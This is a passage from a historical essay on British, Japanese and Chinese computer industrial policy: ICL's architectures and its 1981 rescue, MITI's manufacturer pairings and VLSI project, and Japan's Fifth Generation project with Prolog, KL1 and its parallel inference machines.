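The government's merger of the main British makers left only one company that could develop a large commercial computer, but it did not obviously reduce the number of technical approaches. The 1900's design came from Canada and System 4's from the United States, while the architecture that replaced them was mostly British and owed a good deal to two research projects, MU5 and the Basic Language Machine. Manchester built only one MU5, and the Basic Language Machine never became a product. In France, by contrast, the merger that created CII had ended an original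 line of computers and kept the licensed ones.

ICL also developed two computers that departed much further from ordinary practice. One, the Distributed Array Processor (DAP), was a grid of small processors, 32 by 32 in the first version, which all carried out the same instruction on different data. A conventional processor adds two tables of 1,024 numbers one pair at a time, whereas the DAP gave each of its 1,024 processors one pair and added all the pairs at the same time. On large tables of figures, it ran about a thousand times as fast as a large mainframe. ICL began the project in 1972, with help from a government programme for advanced computer research, and started selling the DAP in 1978.

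The Content-Addressable File Store (CAFS) searched disks with its own circuits, which compared each record with the request as the disk turned and passed on only those that matched. To find every telephone subscriber called Patel in one street, an ordinary computer would have to read records from the disk into memory and have its processor examine them. ICL engineers had the idea in 1962 and began serious work in 1969. In trials with the Post Office's directory enquiries, a prototype searched about a hundred times as fast as conventional methods. The first product, the CAFS 800, appeared in 1979.

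Both designs won awards. Abram, the editor of the oral-history collection Archives of IT, calls them inspirational but not financial successes, and the DAP's market was too narrow to make much difference to ICL's income. Both still survived for years in a company that was repeatedly short of money. State support helped the DAP, and the New Range helped both, because VME/B made it fairly simple to attach a specialised processor to an ordinary 2900. Customers could use one without giving up their existing programs.

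That arrangement also limited technical diversity. Normal business customers could use the DAP or CAFS only through a 2900, and both projects competed for funds with the 2900's own development. CAFS had produced remarkable trial results by 1975, but in 1978 ICL was still struggling to find the money to exploit it. Most of the budget went to the mainframe architecture, and neither project was an alternative to it.

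### Who was locked in?

British governments had favoured ICL and its predecessors as suppliers since 1965. In a written parliamentary answer in March 1968, Benn confirmed that departments would buy from British firms "whenever reasonably possible". Peter Gershon, who began his career at ICL, told an interviewer that the government bought every computer above a certain size from the company, and that the officials using them often resented this.

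The policy damaged both the product and customers' goodwill. GCHQ agreed under pressure to buy a System 4-70 for minor work. Poulden complained that ICL performed badly in every respect because it knew it had a captive customer. He said the machine worked only after GCHQ's own experts had spent a long time on it. Few other customers had such experts. The Foreign Office was so worried about having to buy an ICL machine that it resisted computers altogether.

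The government's purchasing policy did not by itself lock departments in to ICL, because a department could switch suppliers as soon as the policy changed if the cost of conversion was low. By 1981 that cost was evidently high. ICL was then close to failure and forecast a loss of £50 million for the year. IBM's new 4300 machines offered four times as much computing for the money as the models they replaced, the pound was strong, and the British economy was in recession.

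Margaret Thatcher's government opposed industrial rescues, but in March 1981 it offered to guarantee up to £200 million of bank loans to ICL for two years. In *International Computers Ltd*, a statement published in Hansard, the industry secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, explained that about twenty departments relied on more than £300 million of ICL equipment for vital work, including defence, tax collection and social security. He said any doubt about that service would have been "very expensive indeed for the taxpayer". In *Future of ICL*, a letter to Joseph, Hayhoe called the guarantee a breathing space and warned of further problems from the government's dependence on ICL's computers.

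This is better evidence of lock-in than anything in the French case. France could give up CII's architecture because only a few hundred mainframes used it. After more than fifteen years of preferential buying, the British state had so much ICL equipment that a government hostile to subsidies felt obliged to protect the supplier. But the dependence was older than the New Range. In October 1971, three years before the 2900 launch, officials advised against abandoning ICL because its customers, many of them government departments, would face "massive expense" if they lost support for their systems. These customers depended on ICL for maintenance and software, whichever architecture it sold. Joseph's statement also did not compare the cost of moving to IBM with the cost of staying, so it cannot show how much better off the departments would have been with another supplier.

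The government had made new management a condition of the guarantee, and Christopher Laidlaw and Robb Wilmot took over ICL in May 1981. They ordered a review of the mainframe business, which brought in about one third of turnover but took two thirds of research and development spending. For each pound of sales, ICL was spending about four times as much on developing mainframes as on developing its other products. It was supporting five 2900 processors and two operating systems for a market that had stopped growing, while its small computers, office systems and networks were underfunded.

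Within months the managers dropped VME/K and cut the mainframe range to two processors, one of them the 1900-derived ME29. ICL could reduce its commitment to mainframes quickly, but it could not leave the mainframe business without abandoning the customers who provided a third of its sales. The banks lent ICL £270 million in all, which it repaid, so the loan guarantee cost the Treasury nothing.

### Fujitsu's chips

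The review found that ICL did not sell enough computers to justify making its own advanced chips. In October 1981 ICL signed an agreement with Fujitsu covering three kinds of machine. For a new small mainframe, Fujitsu would supply chips and design tools and ICL would do the rest. For a larger one, ICL would design the processor and Fujitsu would manufacture its core. ICL would also sell Fujitsu's biggest IBM-compatible computers under the name Atlas 10.

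The agreement gave ICL access to chips about a year before they went on general sale. ICL had to design its products around unfinished components, but the machines would be competitive for longer if the chips arrived on time. They did, and ICL launched its own two mainframes as Series 39 in 1985. The larger had four times the power of ICL's 2966 of 1981 in half the floor space, and the smaller had half the power in a fifth of the space. Both kept the 2900 architecture and VME.

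Like the comparison of the Polish and Soviet ES computers, this one separates the effect of an architecture from that of its components. New chips made the New Range much faster and smaller without changing the architecture its programs used. This suggests that outdated components were a large part of why it competed poorly around 1980. Processor design had also improved in those years, so not all of the gain came from Fujitsu.

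The Atlas 10 failed, and ICL stopped selling it in 1984, ending the company's last serious chance of becoming an IBM-compatible maker. The British telecommunications company STC bought ICL that year. Fujitsu's role continued to grow, and according to Archives of IT, Fujitsu was ICL's only shareholder by 1998. The state had created ICL as a national champion to keep computing under British control. The company ended up under Japanese ownership, although its architecture remained British.

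### The design and the decision to leave

The New Range has drawn two judgements, that its architecture was excellent and that ICL should never have abandoned its old ranges. Campbell-Kelly comes close to holding both. The two are compatible, because descriptors and virtual machines could be good ideas and still not justify a new operating system, several lost years and the conversion of every customer's programs.

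The critics have to say which old range ICL should have kept. System 4 appeared to have better prospects, and Siemens sold its own descendant of the same RCA design for many years. But RCA had left the computer business, so ICL would have had to continue the line alone, and the more numerous 1900 customers would have needed to convert. Extending the 1900 would have spared those customers and kept GEORGE 3, but it would have disadvantaged the Post Office and other owners of large System 4s. It would also have required a major redesign to handle live transactions. An entirely new architecture was politically attractive because it treated both halves of the company alike.

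The government had encouraged that outcome without choosing the design. Ministers held in 1970 that ICL's products were a matter for its own commercial judgement (Hansard, 1970), and the planners decided without instructions from the state. However, the government had offered its grant for a new range that would replace both old ones, and the two companies had merged on that understanding. Continuing the 1900 would have been hard to reconcile with the promise to Parliament.

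ICL could have chosen the same architecture and still made it much easier for customers to switch. It already had a working 1900 emulator, and offering it with the first 2970 would have let customers buy the new hardware, keep running their old programs and convert them gradually. VME/B would have had time to improve before many businesses relied on it. Customers using emulation would have gained few of the architecture's benefits at first, and supporting two more operating systems would have stretched ICL's programmers further. But ICL accepted that extra work in 1977, after some customers had left. It used emulation again in its 1997 Trimetra computers, this time to run 2900 programs.

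## Japan's support for rival manufacturers, 1971–1980

Japan's government also wanted a national champion in computers. In October 1960 MITI proposed a single state-sponsored company to make the country's computers, partly because the Ministry of Finance was unwilling to subsidise many firms. The manufacturers objected, and according to Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, MITI instead helped with development and sales and left production to them.

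Japan supported computer sales through JECC, a leasing company that MITI and seven manufacturers set up in 1961. JECC bought computers from the makers and rented them to users, so a maker received its money at once instead of waiting years for the rent, as CII had to in France. When a customer returned a machine, however, the maker had to buy it back at its remaining book value, so companies still bore the loss on unpopular computers.

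MITI also restricted imports and steered public bodies towards Japanese machines. Anchordoguy (1988) estimates in *Mastering the market* that about a quarter of domestically made computers were in government offices in the 1960s. In 1970 IBM was still the largest supplier, with 31.9 per cent of installed computers by value. Fujitsu and Hitachi had 16 per cent each and NEC had 11.9 per cent. Each of the three had a much smaller share of the home market than ICL had in Britain.

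### Six companies in three pairs

In April 1971 the government decided to open the computer market to foreign competition by the end of 1975. To prepare, MITI asked the six main manufacturers to form three pairs. Fujitsu paired with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi Electric with Oki. This also gave the Ministry of Finance fewer recipients to pay.

Japan's subsidy to the three pairs of manufacturers almost certainly totalled about 57 billion yen between 1972 and 1976. Shimamoto writes that each pair received that much, but *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers*, from the computer museum of IPSJ, Japan's main computing society, appears to give the figure for all three together. The original budget was 34.1 billion yen for three years, which comes to about 57 billion over five years at the same annual rate. At the exchange rates of the time, the total was about twice the £40 million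 of launching aid that Britain gave ICL, but Japan divided it among three pairs.

Most of the six had begun with American designs. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Brief History* lists Hitachi's partnership with RCA, NEC's with Honeywell, Toshiba's with General Electric and Mitsubishi's with SDS, the Californian company whose computers CII also sold. Oki had a joint venture with Sperry Rand, and only Fujitsu had no foreign partner.

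MITI had tried in an earlier project to bring Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu onto a common architecture. The state telephone company was developing a standard computer with the same three firms and intended to buy the result. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* notes that MITI did not intend to buy the result of its own project. The ministry therefore had less influence over what the companies built. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, describes a joint venture to create a common programming language for the three firms' machines. It failed completely, partly because Hitachi and Fujitsu had decided to follow IBM's architecture while NEC kept the one it had inherited from Honeywell.

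The pairs announced their new computers in 1974. Fujitsu and Hitachi's M Series used an architecture based on IBM's System/370. Of the first four models, Fujitsu was responsible for the M-190 and M-160, and Hitachi for the M-180 and M-170. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *【NEC,Toshiba】 ACOS Series 77*, NEC and Toshiba's ACOS series had three different architectures, for small, medium and large machines. Their pairing made some technical sense because Honeywell had bought General Electric's computer business in 1970. Mitsubishi and Oki produced the COSMO series.

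The paired companies cooperated little, and the pairs served mainly to divide research money. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) reports considerable conflict between the partners, especially Fujitsu and Hitachi, and finds that the six companies remained largely independent. Fujitsu announced a new flagship, the M-200, in 1978, and Hitachi followed with its own M-200H.

Japan thus kept several mainframe makers and at least two incompatible mainframe families, although both families followed American architectures. NEC was still announcing new ACOS machines in 1998, so a Japanese maker could evidently survive for decades without IBM compatibility.

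### The VLSI project, 1976–1980

In 1975 Japanese companies expected IBM to introduce a "future system" built with very large-scale integrated (VLSI) chips, which would hold many more circuits than existing ones. Politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party thought Japan had too many computer makers to respond and called for a more unified organisation. The companies opposed this, and MITI itself doubted that a large joint effort would work. The eventual compromise was a four-year research association with five members. Oki, which was in financial trouble, was left out.

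The association spent about 73 billion yen, of which the state provided 29 billion, according to METI, MITI's successor. Sakakibara gives slightly different figures and adds that the state's share consisted of interest-free loans.

The companies divided the research according to how close it was to their products. About 100 researchers worked in a joint laboratory on "common and basic" technology, such as the quality of silicon crystals and ways of drawing very fine patterns on them. Applied work went to two other laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba. Researchers in these two laboratories were scattered among the companies and exchanged little information. The project did not include computer architecture.

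The companies argued for about half a year over where to put the joint laboratory before settling on a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki. The laboratory had six teams, each with members from several companies. The researchers' own employers continued to assess their performance, and all the researchers returned to those employers when the project ended.

Three of the six teams worked on microfabrication, chiefly lithography, which transfers a circuit pattern to the silicon. Manufacturers usually shone light through a patterned mask. The project developed three kinds of equipment that used an electron beam instead and could draw lines a micrometre wide or less. The association applied for more than a thousand patents, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Sixteen per cent of the applications listed inventors from different companies, which suggests modest collaboration.

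The main technical forecast was wrong. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) explains that planners expected chip-makers to need electron beams in the 1980s, but engineers kept improving optical lithography, which delayed the need. Nikon introduced a successful optical machine in 1980, and Canon followed in 1983. Both had sold equipment or services to the VLSI project without being members or sharing its research results. The three microfabrication teams offered little protection against a mistake about the whole field, and it helped that companies outside the association were pursuing optical lithography.

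The project still coincided with a rise in Japanese chip-making. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment fell from 70–80 per cent in the project's first years to about 50 per cent in 1980. Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988. Sigurdson calls the project a tremendous boost, but also reports that some company insiders thought it had helped only the equipment makers. He credits much of the later success to strict quality control and to the companies' ability to pay for chip factories with income from other businesses.

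Sigurdson estimates that the project added research money equal to 3–4 per cent of Japanese companies' chip sales in its early years, a large increase for a research budget. But METI estimates that government subsidies never exceeded 0.3–0.5 per cent of the five companies' total sales between 1973 and 1984. The money could therefore speed up their chip research considerably without making the companies dependent on it.

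### Selling to IBM's customers

The M Series allowed Fujitsu and Hitachi to sell processors to IBM's customers, who kept their existing software, disks and printers. Fujitsu reached the American market through the Amdahl Corporation, and eventually owned about 30 per cent of the company. Fujitsu manufactured Amdahl's 470 V/6. TIME's *COMPUTERS* reported that the insurer Massachusetts Mutual, a longtime IBM customer, paid $5.5 million for one, $1.3 million less than the price of IBM's equivalent.

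The timing shows that the VLSI project did not create Japan's business in IBM-compatible mainframes. Fujitsu completed the M-190 in November 1975, four months before the project began, with help from earlier MITI grants. It was the first mainframe made entirely with large-scale integrated circuits, each containing 100 logic gates. Japanese exports of compatible machines also began in the mid-1970s, and Fujitsu overtook IBM in Japan in 1980. The Shashi's *The IBM-compatible line and SE selling that seized the domestic lead (1974)* attributes this partly to the compatible range. Fujitsu's chips were good enough that ICL turned to the company for help in 1981.

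Compatibility also tied the two companies to IBM's decisions, as it had the builders of the ES computers, though the Japanese companies followed IBM more quickly and with better components. In 1981 IBM lengthened its memory addresses from 24 bits to 31, which raised the memory a program could address from about 16 million characters to about 2 billion. Fujitsu and Hitachi adopted the change. The next year a dispute broke out with IBM over the development of compatible machines. When IBM announced another new architecture in 2000, the makers of compatible mainframes stopped developing and selling them.

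### Who deserves the credit?

In *Computers, Inc*, Anchordoguy attributes the industry's progress to both government help and domestic competition. Protection and cheap finance gave the companies time to catch up, joint research improved their technology, and rivalry kept them from becoming complacent. Shimamoto agrees that the combination worked but regards it as largely accidental, because MITI had first wanted one company and accepted competition only when the manufacturers resisted.

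MITI's civil aircraft programme shows what the rejected plan might have looked like. In 1959 the state and six manufacturers created a single company to design, build and sell the YS-11 airliner. The manufacturers made parts under contract and were paid their costs plus a profit, so they had little reason to save money or find out what airlines wanted. The company lost 14.5 billion yen in the 1970 financial year alone. Aircraft differ from computers, and these manufacturers already got most of their aircraft work from military orders. Still, MITI did much worse when it removed competition and took on the financial risk itself.

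Another explanation gives more weight to the companies' own resources. All were large electrical manufacturers whose other products gave them money, factories and experience with components. ICL and CII had far fewer such resources. This difference probably explains much of Fujitsu's advantage in chips, but it cannot explain everything, because General Electric and RCA were also large electronics companies and both left the computer business.

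IBM's openness also helped. In 1960 MITI obtained licences to IBM's basic computer patents for Japanese companies, in return for allowing IBM's subsidiary to send its profits home. IBM's manuals also described how its instructions worked. Access to IBM's design made compatible computers possible, but the Japanese machines were worth buying because of their good components. Soviet engineers had the manuals too, and their copies were slower and less reliable.

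MITI's poor record in software is a reason not to give its methods too much credit. From 1973 to 1976 the ministry divided 3 billion yen among 40 software houses, organised in five groups, to write standard program modules. Cusumano finds that the groups produced little or nothing customers wanted. Another programme bought or financed 70 software packages, but spread its money over many small firms without enough expertise.

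Joint research could also make rivals' machines more alike. According to Netlib, an online archive of scientific computing, MITI's joint projects partly explain why Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi supercomputers shared many design features.

### Spreading subsidies in China

The effect of competition in Japan cannot be separated from the effects of protection, large parent companies and good timing. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of spreading subsidies across companies, using data on medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. Its main subsidy estimate uses more than 800,000 yearly observations of companies with no foreign owners and at most a minority state shareholding.

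The researchers measured how widely each city spread its subsidies within an industry. They squared each recipient's share of the money, added the squares and subtracted the total from one. The score is 0 if one company gets everything, 0.67 if three companies get equal shares and 0.83 if six do. For each company, the researchers left out its own subsidy so that its success in attracting money would not distort the result. They then compared changes in this score with changes in that company's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials.

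Productivity was about 3.9 per cent higher when subsidies were completely dispersed than when they were completely concentrated. The difference was 8.6 to 10.3 per cent for tax holidays and 5.7 to 8.5 per cent for cheap loans. For a company that receives no subsidy itself, the estimate implies a gain of about 2.6 per cent when the number of companies receiving equal subsidies rises from one to three, and only another 0.65 per cent when it rises to six. Cities and industries usually differed by less than the full range, and a typical difference in how they spread subsidies corresponds to about 1.3 per cent in productivity. The estimated subsidy effect roughly tripled when the analysis gave more weight to support for younger companies.

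Other results were less favourable. Where subsidies were spread more widely, market share shifted slightly less towards the most productive companies. Directing subsidies to industries that were already competitive had no clear effect. In most estimates, higher tariffs in competitive industries were associated with lower productivity. This gives little support to the protection half of Anchordoguy's explanation, although China in those years was not trying to catch up with a single dominant company like IBM.

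The study was observational. A city with many healthy companies in an industry may spread its subsidies widely and also see productivity rise for other reasons. Excluding each company's own subsidy and tracking the same companies over time reduces this problem but does not remove it. Aghion and colleagues also caution that China's home market could support several large producers in most industries. A smaller country might lose more from dividing production, and this was the main argument for national champions in computers.

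Later research, reported by Phys.org as *Chinese government's corporate subsidies have had little effect on firms' productivity*, concerns whether subsidies work at all rather than how to divide them. Its finding is compatible with that of the 2015 study, in which receiving a subsidy was itself associated with only about 1 per cent higher productivity.

The more serious limit for judging the choice of computer architectures is that productivity mostly captures cheaper ways of making existing products, and the researchers considered their data on new products unreliable. A company that made IBM-compatible computers efficiently would score well, while one spending heavily on an original architecture might score badly for years, even if others later used its ideas. The score also would not show whether customers could afford to switch to another design.

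Under the theory behind the study, policy should reduce variety. Without intervention, two companies avoid competing by making different products. A tax advantage for one product draws both into the same market, where each has to cut its costs to stay ahead of the other. Fujitsu and Hitachi similarly competed hard with computers of the same architecture. The Chinese results are therefore evidence for supporting rivals, but they do not show that rivals will try different technical approaches.

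## How the Fifth Generation computer was designed, 1979–1992

By the late 1970s Fujitsu and Hitachi were competing with IBM on IBM's own architecture and had little commercial reason to try an unfamiliar one, but MITI decided that its next computer project should try one. Koichi Furukawa, later one of the project's research directors, described the change of policy in an account reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). According to Furukawa, earlier national projects had helped Japanese companies catch up with foreign technology, while the new one would develop original technology, despite the risks, as a contribution to world science.

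The motive was partly diplomatic. Foreign critics accused Japan of exploiting other countries' research without contributing any, so MITI invited overseas researchers to take part and presented the results at open conferences. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the research, gave an economic reason in an interview with Creative Computing (1984), saying that individual companies could handle work with short-term benefits and a national project was for everything else. That is a reasonable case for public money, but it also meant that nobody could use sales to judge whether the project was going well, so any change of course would depend on the judgement of its managers and the ministries funding it.

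### Five fields and one choice

MITI asked JIPDEC, a government-backed computing centre, to investigate a computer that would depart from existing theory. From 1979 to 1981, about a hundred people from universities, companies and government laboratories held well over a hundred meetings. The name "Fifth Generation" came from the usual way of numbering computer generations by their components: valves, transistors, integrated circuits and then very large-scale integrated chips. The fifth generation would instead differ in how it worked.

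According to Furukawa, the committee discussed five technologies:

- computers that draw inferences from stored knowledge
- systems for very large databases and "knowledge bases"
- high-performance workstations
- distributed computers, with different machines for different functions
- supercomputers for scientific calculation

MITI's committee used broad criteria to choose a field of research, weighing subjects by their originality, future importance, social value and fit with government policy. Unlike ICL's planners, who had compared rival architectures, the committee was comparing subjects that barely competed with each other.

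By the end of 1980 the Fifth Generation's planners had settled on inference from knowledge bases, using many processors in parallel. Japan also continued work in other fields. *Introduction to the fifth generation* records that MITI announced the Fifth Generation in October 1981 alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. In January 1982 the ministry began a separate supercomputer project with six manufacturers.

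The plan was to build, within ten years, a prototype with a thousand processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). It also made a logic programming language the boundary between hardware and software. The committee had therefore chosen the machine's general architecture before anyone had built a large parallel computer of this kind.

### The argument for logic

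In logic programming, a program consists of facts and rules, and the machine derives answers from them. Kowalski (1982), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, thought the extent of the project's commitment to this approach was perhaps its most surprising feature. He explained it with an argument of Fuchi's, that four separate fields were already moving towards logic:

1. Software engineers were writing precise specifications of what a program should do, usually in symbolic logic. A logic programming system could run some of these specifications directly.
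2. A relational database is a collection of facts, and its query languages were based on logic.
3. Designers of parallel computers favoured languages in which a variable never changes once it has a value, so that one processor cannot overwrite a number another is using. These languages are restricted forms of functional programming, which Kowalski in turn considered a special case of logic programming.
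4. Expert systems, which imitated specialists such as doctors, stored their knowledge as "if… then" rules. Many grammars for analysing human language had a similar form.

Kowalski called logic programming the "missing link" between artificial intelligence and parallel hardware. The obvious alternative was Lisp, the language used for most expert systems, and researchers were also developing parallel machines for functional languages.

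Fuchi's argument is stronger on what logic can express than on how fast a machine can run it. A language that includes several others as special cases may be harder to run efficiently than any of them. Kowalski, a founder of logic programming and hardly a neutral judge of its prospects, could point out that a Prolog compiler matched a simple version of Lisp on an ordinary computer, but nobody had comparable evidence for a thousand processors.

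### Prolog's French origins

Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, began as a by-product of research on understanding French. Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille wanted a computer to read simple sentences and answer questions about them. In the summer of 1971 Colmerauer invited Kowalski, then an expert in automated theorem-proving at Edinburgh. In *The Marseille-Edinburgh Connection*, Kowalski (2024) recalls that they talked for four days and much of four nights, and found that the same procedure could prove a theorem and analyse a sentence. Theorem-proving was then out of fashion, largely because researchers at MIT had argued against it, and work on the method Kowalski used was declining sharply worldwide.

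IRIA, the research institute of the Plan Calcul, paid for early work on Prolog. In *The birth of Prolog*, Colmerauer and Roussel (1992) report a grant of 122,000 francs in February 1972, for 18 months. It paid for a terminal, a link to a computer in Grenoble, a secretary and a researcher. Their group had a first version of Prolog running that autumn. In October 1973 IRIA renewed the contract with 316,880 francs for two and a half years. The group developed Prolog on the Grenoble computer, an IBM System/360, although IRIA had been founded to make France less dependent on IBM.

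The two grants came to about 440,000 francs over four years, a small part of IRIA's spending. The contracts were loosely defined as work on communicating with computers in French, and nobody had planned to produce a programming language. The grants kept an unfashionable approach going until other people could use it. The group sent Prolog to Budapest, Warsaw and Toronto and helped to install it in Edinburgh, and other researchers took copies themselves.

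### How Prolog finds an answer

Suppose a traveller wants to get from Paris to Marseille with one change of train. A Prolog program for the problem might consist of three facts and a rule:

```
train(paris, lille).
train(paris, lyon).
train(lyon, marseille).

change(From, To, Via) :- train(From, Via), train(Via, To).
```

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, which stand for values not yet known. The rule means that a traveller can go from one city to another by way of a third if trains run from the first to the third and from the third to the second. To find out where to change, the traveller enters the query `change(paris, marseille, Via)`.

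1. Prolog compares the query with the rule's conclusion. They match if `From` is Paris and `To` is Marseille. Filling in variables so that two expressions become identical is called unification.
2. The rule replaces the query with two goals, `train(paris, Via)` and `train(Via, marseille)`.
3. Prolog takes the first goal and tries the facts in order. The first one matches if `Via` is Lille.
4. The second goal is now `train(lille, marseille)`. No fact matches it, so this attempt fails.
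5. Prolog returns to its most recent choice, erases Lille and tries the next fact. This is backtracking. `Via` becomes Lyon.
6. The second goal is now `train(lyon, marseille)`, which matches the third fact. The answer is Lyon.

Each successful match counts as one logical inference, so this query took four. The programmer defined a connection, and Prolog did the search. With a different query, the same rule would list every city a traveller could reach from Paris with one change.

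### Sharing the work among processors

Processors can speed up the search by trying the alternatives at the same time, with one following the line to Lille and another the line to Lyon. Researchers call this or-parallelism, and Kowalski thought it the easiest kind of parallelism to build. Hitoshi Aida and Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the 1981 conference, had already tested a small machine that used 16 microprocessors for the search and 8 more for communication. But each branch needs its own copy of the variables, and six choices in a row, with ten options each, produce a million branches, most of them useless.

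Another way, and-parallelism, is to work on both goals at once. One processor looks for trains from Paris and finds Lille, while the other looks for trains to Marseille and finds Lyon. They have given `Via` different values, so they must reconcile their answers. This is trivial with three trains, but with thousands of candidates on each side, the processors could spend more time reconciling answers than they saved. The method works well when the goals have no variables in common.

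Backtracking also works badly for some programs even on a single processor. If a program prints a ticket and then backtracks, it cannot undo the printing. Operating systems constantly take actions that backtracking cannot undo, such as writing to disks and responding to several users. Furukawa described the lack of concurrency, the ability to run activities side by side and have them communicate, as a serious problem inherent in Prolog.

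### Guarded Horn Clauses and KL1

Two groups abroad had already changed logic programming to deal with this. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory had designed the Relational Language in London, and Ehud Shapiro had designed Concurrent Prolog in Israel. After studying both, Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler language, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), which ICOT published in 1985. A Horn clause is a statement of the form "A if B and C", like the train rule. The guard is a test that decides whether to use a clause:

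1. Each goal becomes a separate process, and all the processes can run at the same time.
2. A process looks for a clause that fits and tests its guard. It may read variables at this point but may not fill in any that belong to other processes. If it needs a value that is missing, it waits.
3. Once a guard succeeds, the process commits to that clause and discards the others permanently.
4. It can then fill in shared variables, which allows any processes waiting for them to continue.

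Shapiro (1989), in *The Family of Concurrent Logic Programming Languages*, uses an example to show why it is useful for a process to wait for its inputs. A program adds up the list 1, 2 by working out 0 + 1 and then adding 2 to the result. If the machine can do the two additions in any order, it may start with the second, guess that the missing number is 2, get 4, and fail when the first addition gives 1. If the second addition waits for the result of the first, it doesn't have to guess.

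In the train problem, a GHC process that commits to Lille cannot go back and try Lyon, so the program fails even though an answer exists. The programmer has to organise the search. One process could put every city with a train from Paris into a shared list, first Lille and then Lyon, while a second checked each city for a train to Marseille as it appeared. This takes more thought than the Prolog version, but the processes can run for as long as necessary, exchange messages and never have to undo anything.

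ICOT built its main language, KL1, on GHC. A KL1 programmer could add annotations saying which processor should do each piece of work, and moving work between processors did not change the program's meaning. Furukawa called GHC the project's most important achievement, because a fixed language let one group develop hardware to run it while others wrote software.

### Why logic programmers disagreed

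Many Prolog users valued the language largely for its automatic search. If a Prolog search finishes and every branch fails, the program has shown that no answer follows from its facts and rules. A failure in GHC may only mean that a process committed to the wrong clause. Shapiro, however, argued that the concurrent languages kept important advantages of logic programming, such as the ability to read a program as a set of logical statements, and added powerful ways to write communicating processes.

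Some researchers outside ICOT wanted to keep Prolog and run it in parallel where that was safe. Hermenegildo's *A Trip Report* describes a 1988 visit to ICOT to discuss his work on running goals in parallel when they do not depend on each other. Four years later, Haridi and Sundström wrote in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that KL1 should incorporate Prolog's style of programming, which they considered vital for building knowledge-processing tools. They were friendly critics, but their request concerned a central part of the original plan. ICOT had chosen logic so that one language would serve both artificial intelligence and parallel hardware, but KL1 suited the hardware better than it suited people writing artificial intelligence tools.

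*The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987) reported a result in KL1's favour. Two programs analysed the grammar of three English sentences on the same model of computer. The Prolog program took 112.5, 23.5 and 61.5 seconds, and the GHC program took 1.75, 0.77 and 1.01 seconds. The GHC program also used a different method, exploring the possible analyses side by side instead of one after another, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the language. It does show that a well-organised search could be far faster than an automatic one.

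### PSI, a workstation for Prolog

ICOT's researchers first needed computers to write their programs on. Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues described the design in *The Personal Sequential Inference Machine (PSI)* in 1983. PSI was a single-user machine with one processor, a screen with several windows and a mouse. Its machine language was a version of Prolog called KL0. Every item in memory carried an eight-bit tag that showed what kind of data it was and whether a variable had a value yet, which made unification faster.

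PSI's designers aimed for 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS, about as fast as the best-known Prolog system on a large DEC computer. At 30,000 LIPS, PSI could in principle answer the train query more than 7,000 times a second. Its greater advantage was its memory of up to 16 million words, compared with the DEC system's limit of 256,000 words per user. Its operating system, SIMPOS, was written in an extended Prolog called ESP.

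Mitsubishi Electric began selling PSI in 1986, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *MELCOM PSI*, and announced a model more than three times as fast the next year. ICOT then connected the processors from these workstations into a parallel computer, the Multi-PSI. Only the network hardware had to be new, so programmers could start writing in KL1 years before the final machines were ready.

### Five parallel inference machines

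For the last stage, ICOT commissioned five parallel inference machines (PIMs), which all ran KL1 but connected their processors differently. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives their maximum sizes.

| Model | Processors | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 groups of eight, each group sharing a memory |
| PIM/m | 256 | A grid of separate processors, compatible with the Multi-PSI |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 groups of eight, connected through a central switch |
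| PIM/k | 16 | One group with two levels of fast local memory |
| PIM/i | 16 | Two groups of eight, for experiments within a group |

The committee had proposed a prototype with a thousand processors. ICOT reached that number only across five separate machines, which had 1,056 processors in total. The largest had about half that many.

The speed target was easier to meet. *Parallel Inference System*, ICOT's 1992 description, reports that each processor in the two main models performs 300,000 to 600,000 KL1 steps a second, and a full PIM/p about 250 million. The PIM/p figure is towards the lower end of the original range of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. But the test program joined two lists, a short, repetitive job that shows such a machine at its best. A KL1 step is also not quite the same as a Prolog inference, as one reviewer noted in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, because a KL1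 processor never has to keep track of alternatives it might return to.

### PIMOS and the demonstrations

The PIM operating system, PIMOS, was written in KL1. KL1 suited the job because a process can send a request that contains an empty variable for the reply. A program that needs a record from a disk, for example, sends the request and carries on with other work. The process in charge of the disk later fills in the variable, and the program waits only if it cannot continue without the record. PIMOS also spread its management work over many processors so that none became a bottleneck.

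The most successful demonstration was MGTP, a program that proves theorems. Theorem-proving is hard to divide among processors in advance, because nobody can tell which lines of argument will branch into thousands of others and which will quickly end. MGTP therefore handed out new work while it ran. ICOT reported that the program ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, about 86 per cent of the ideal speed-up.

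With MGTP, a program built on top of KL1, ICOT's programmers also restored some of the logical search they had removed from the language itself. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, describes Helic-II, a legal reasoning system that predicted possible judgments in criminal cases. One part compared the facts with earlier cases, and the other used MGTP to apply rules from the penal code.

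Other programs compared protein sequences, helped design chips and stored biological data. By the final stage ICOT had more than 50 research themes, including about 20 parallel applications. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports speeds on these problems dozens to hundreds of times those of a single processor. These figures are good evidence that KL1 could keep many processors busy on irregular problems, which was an achievement in 1992, but they don't show how a good Lisp or C program would have done on the same problems.

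### Money and people

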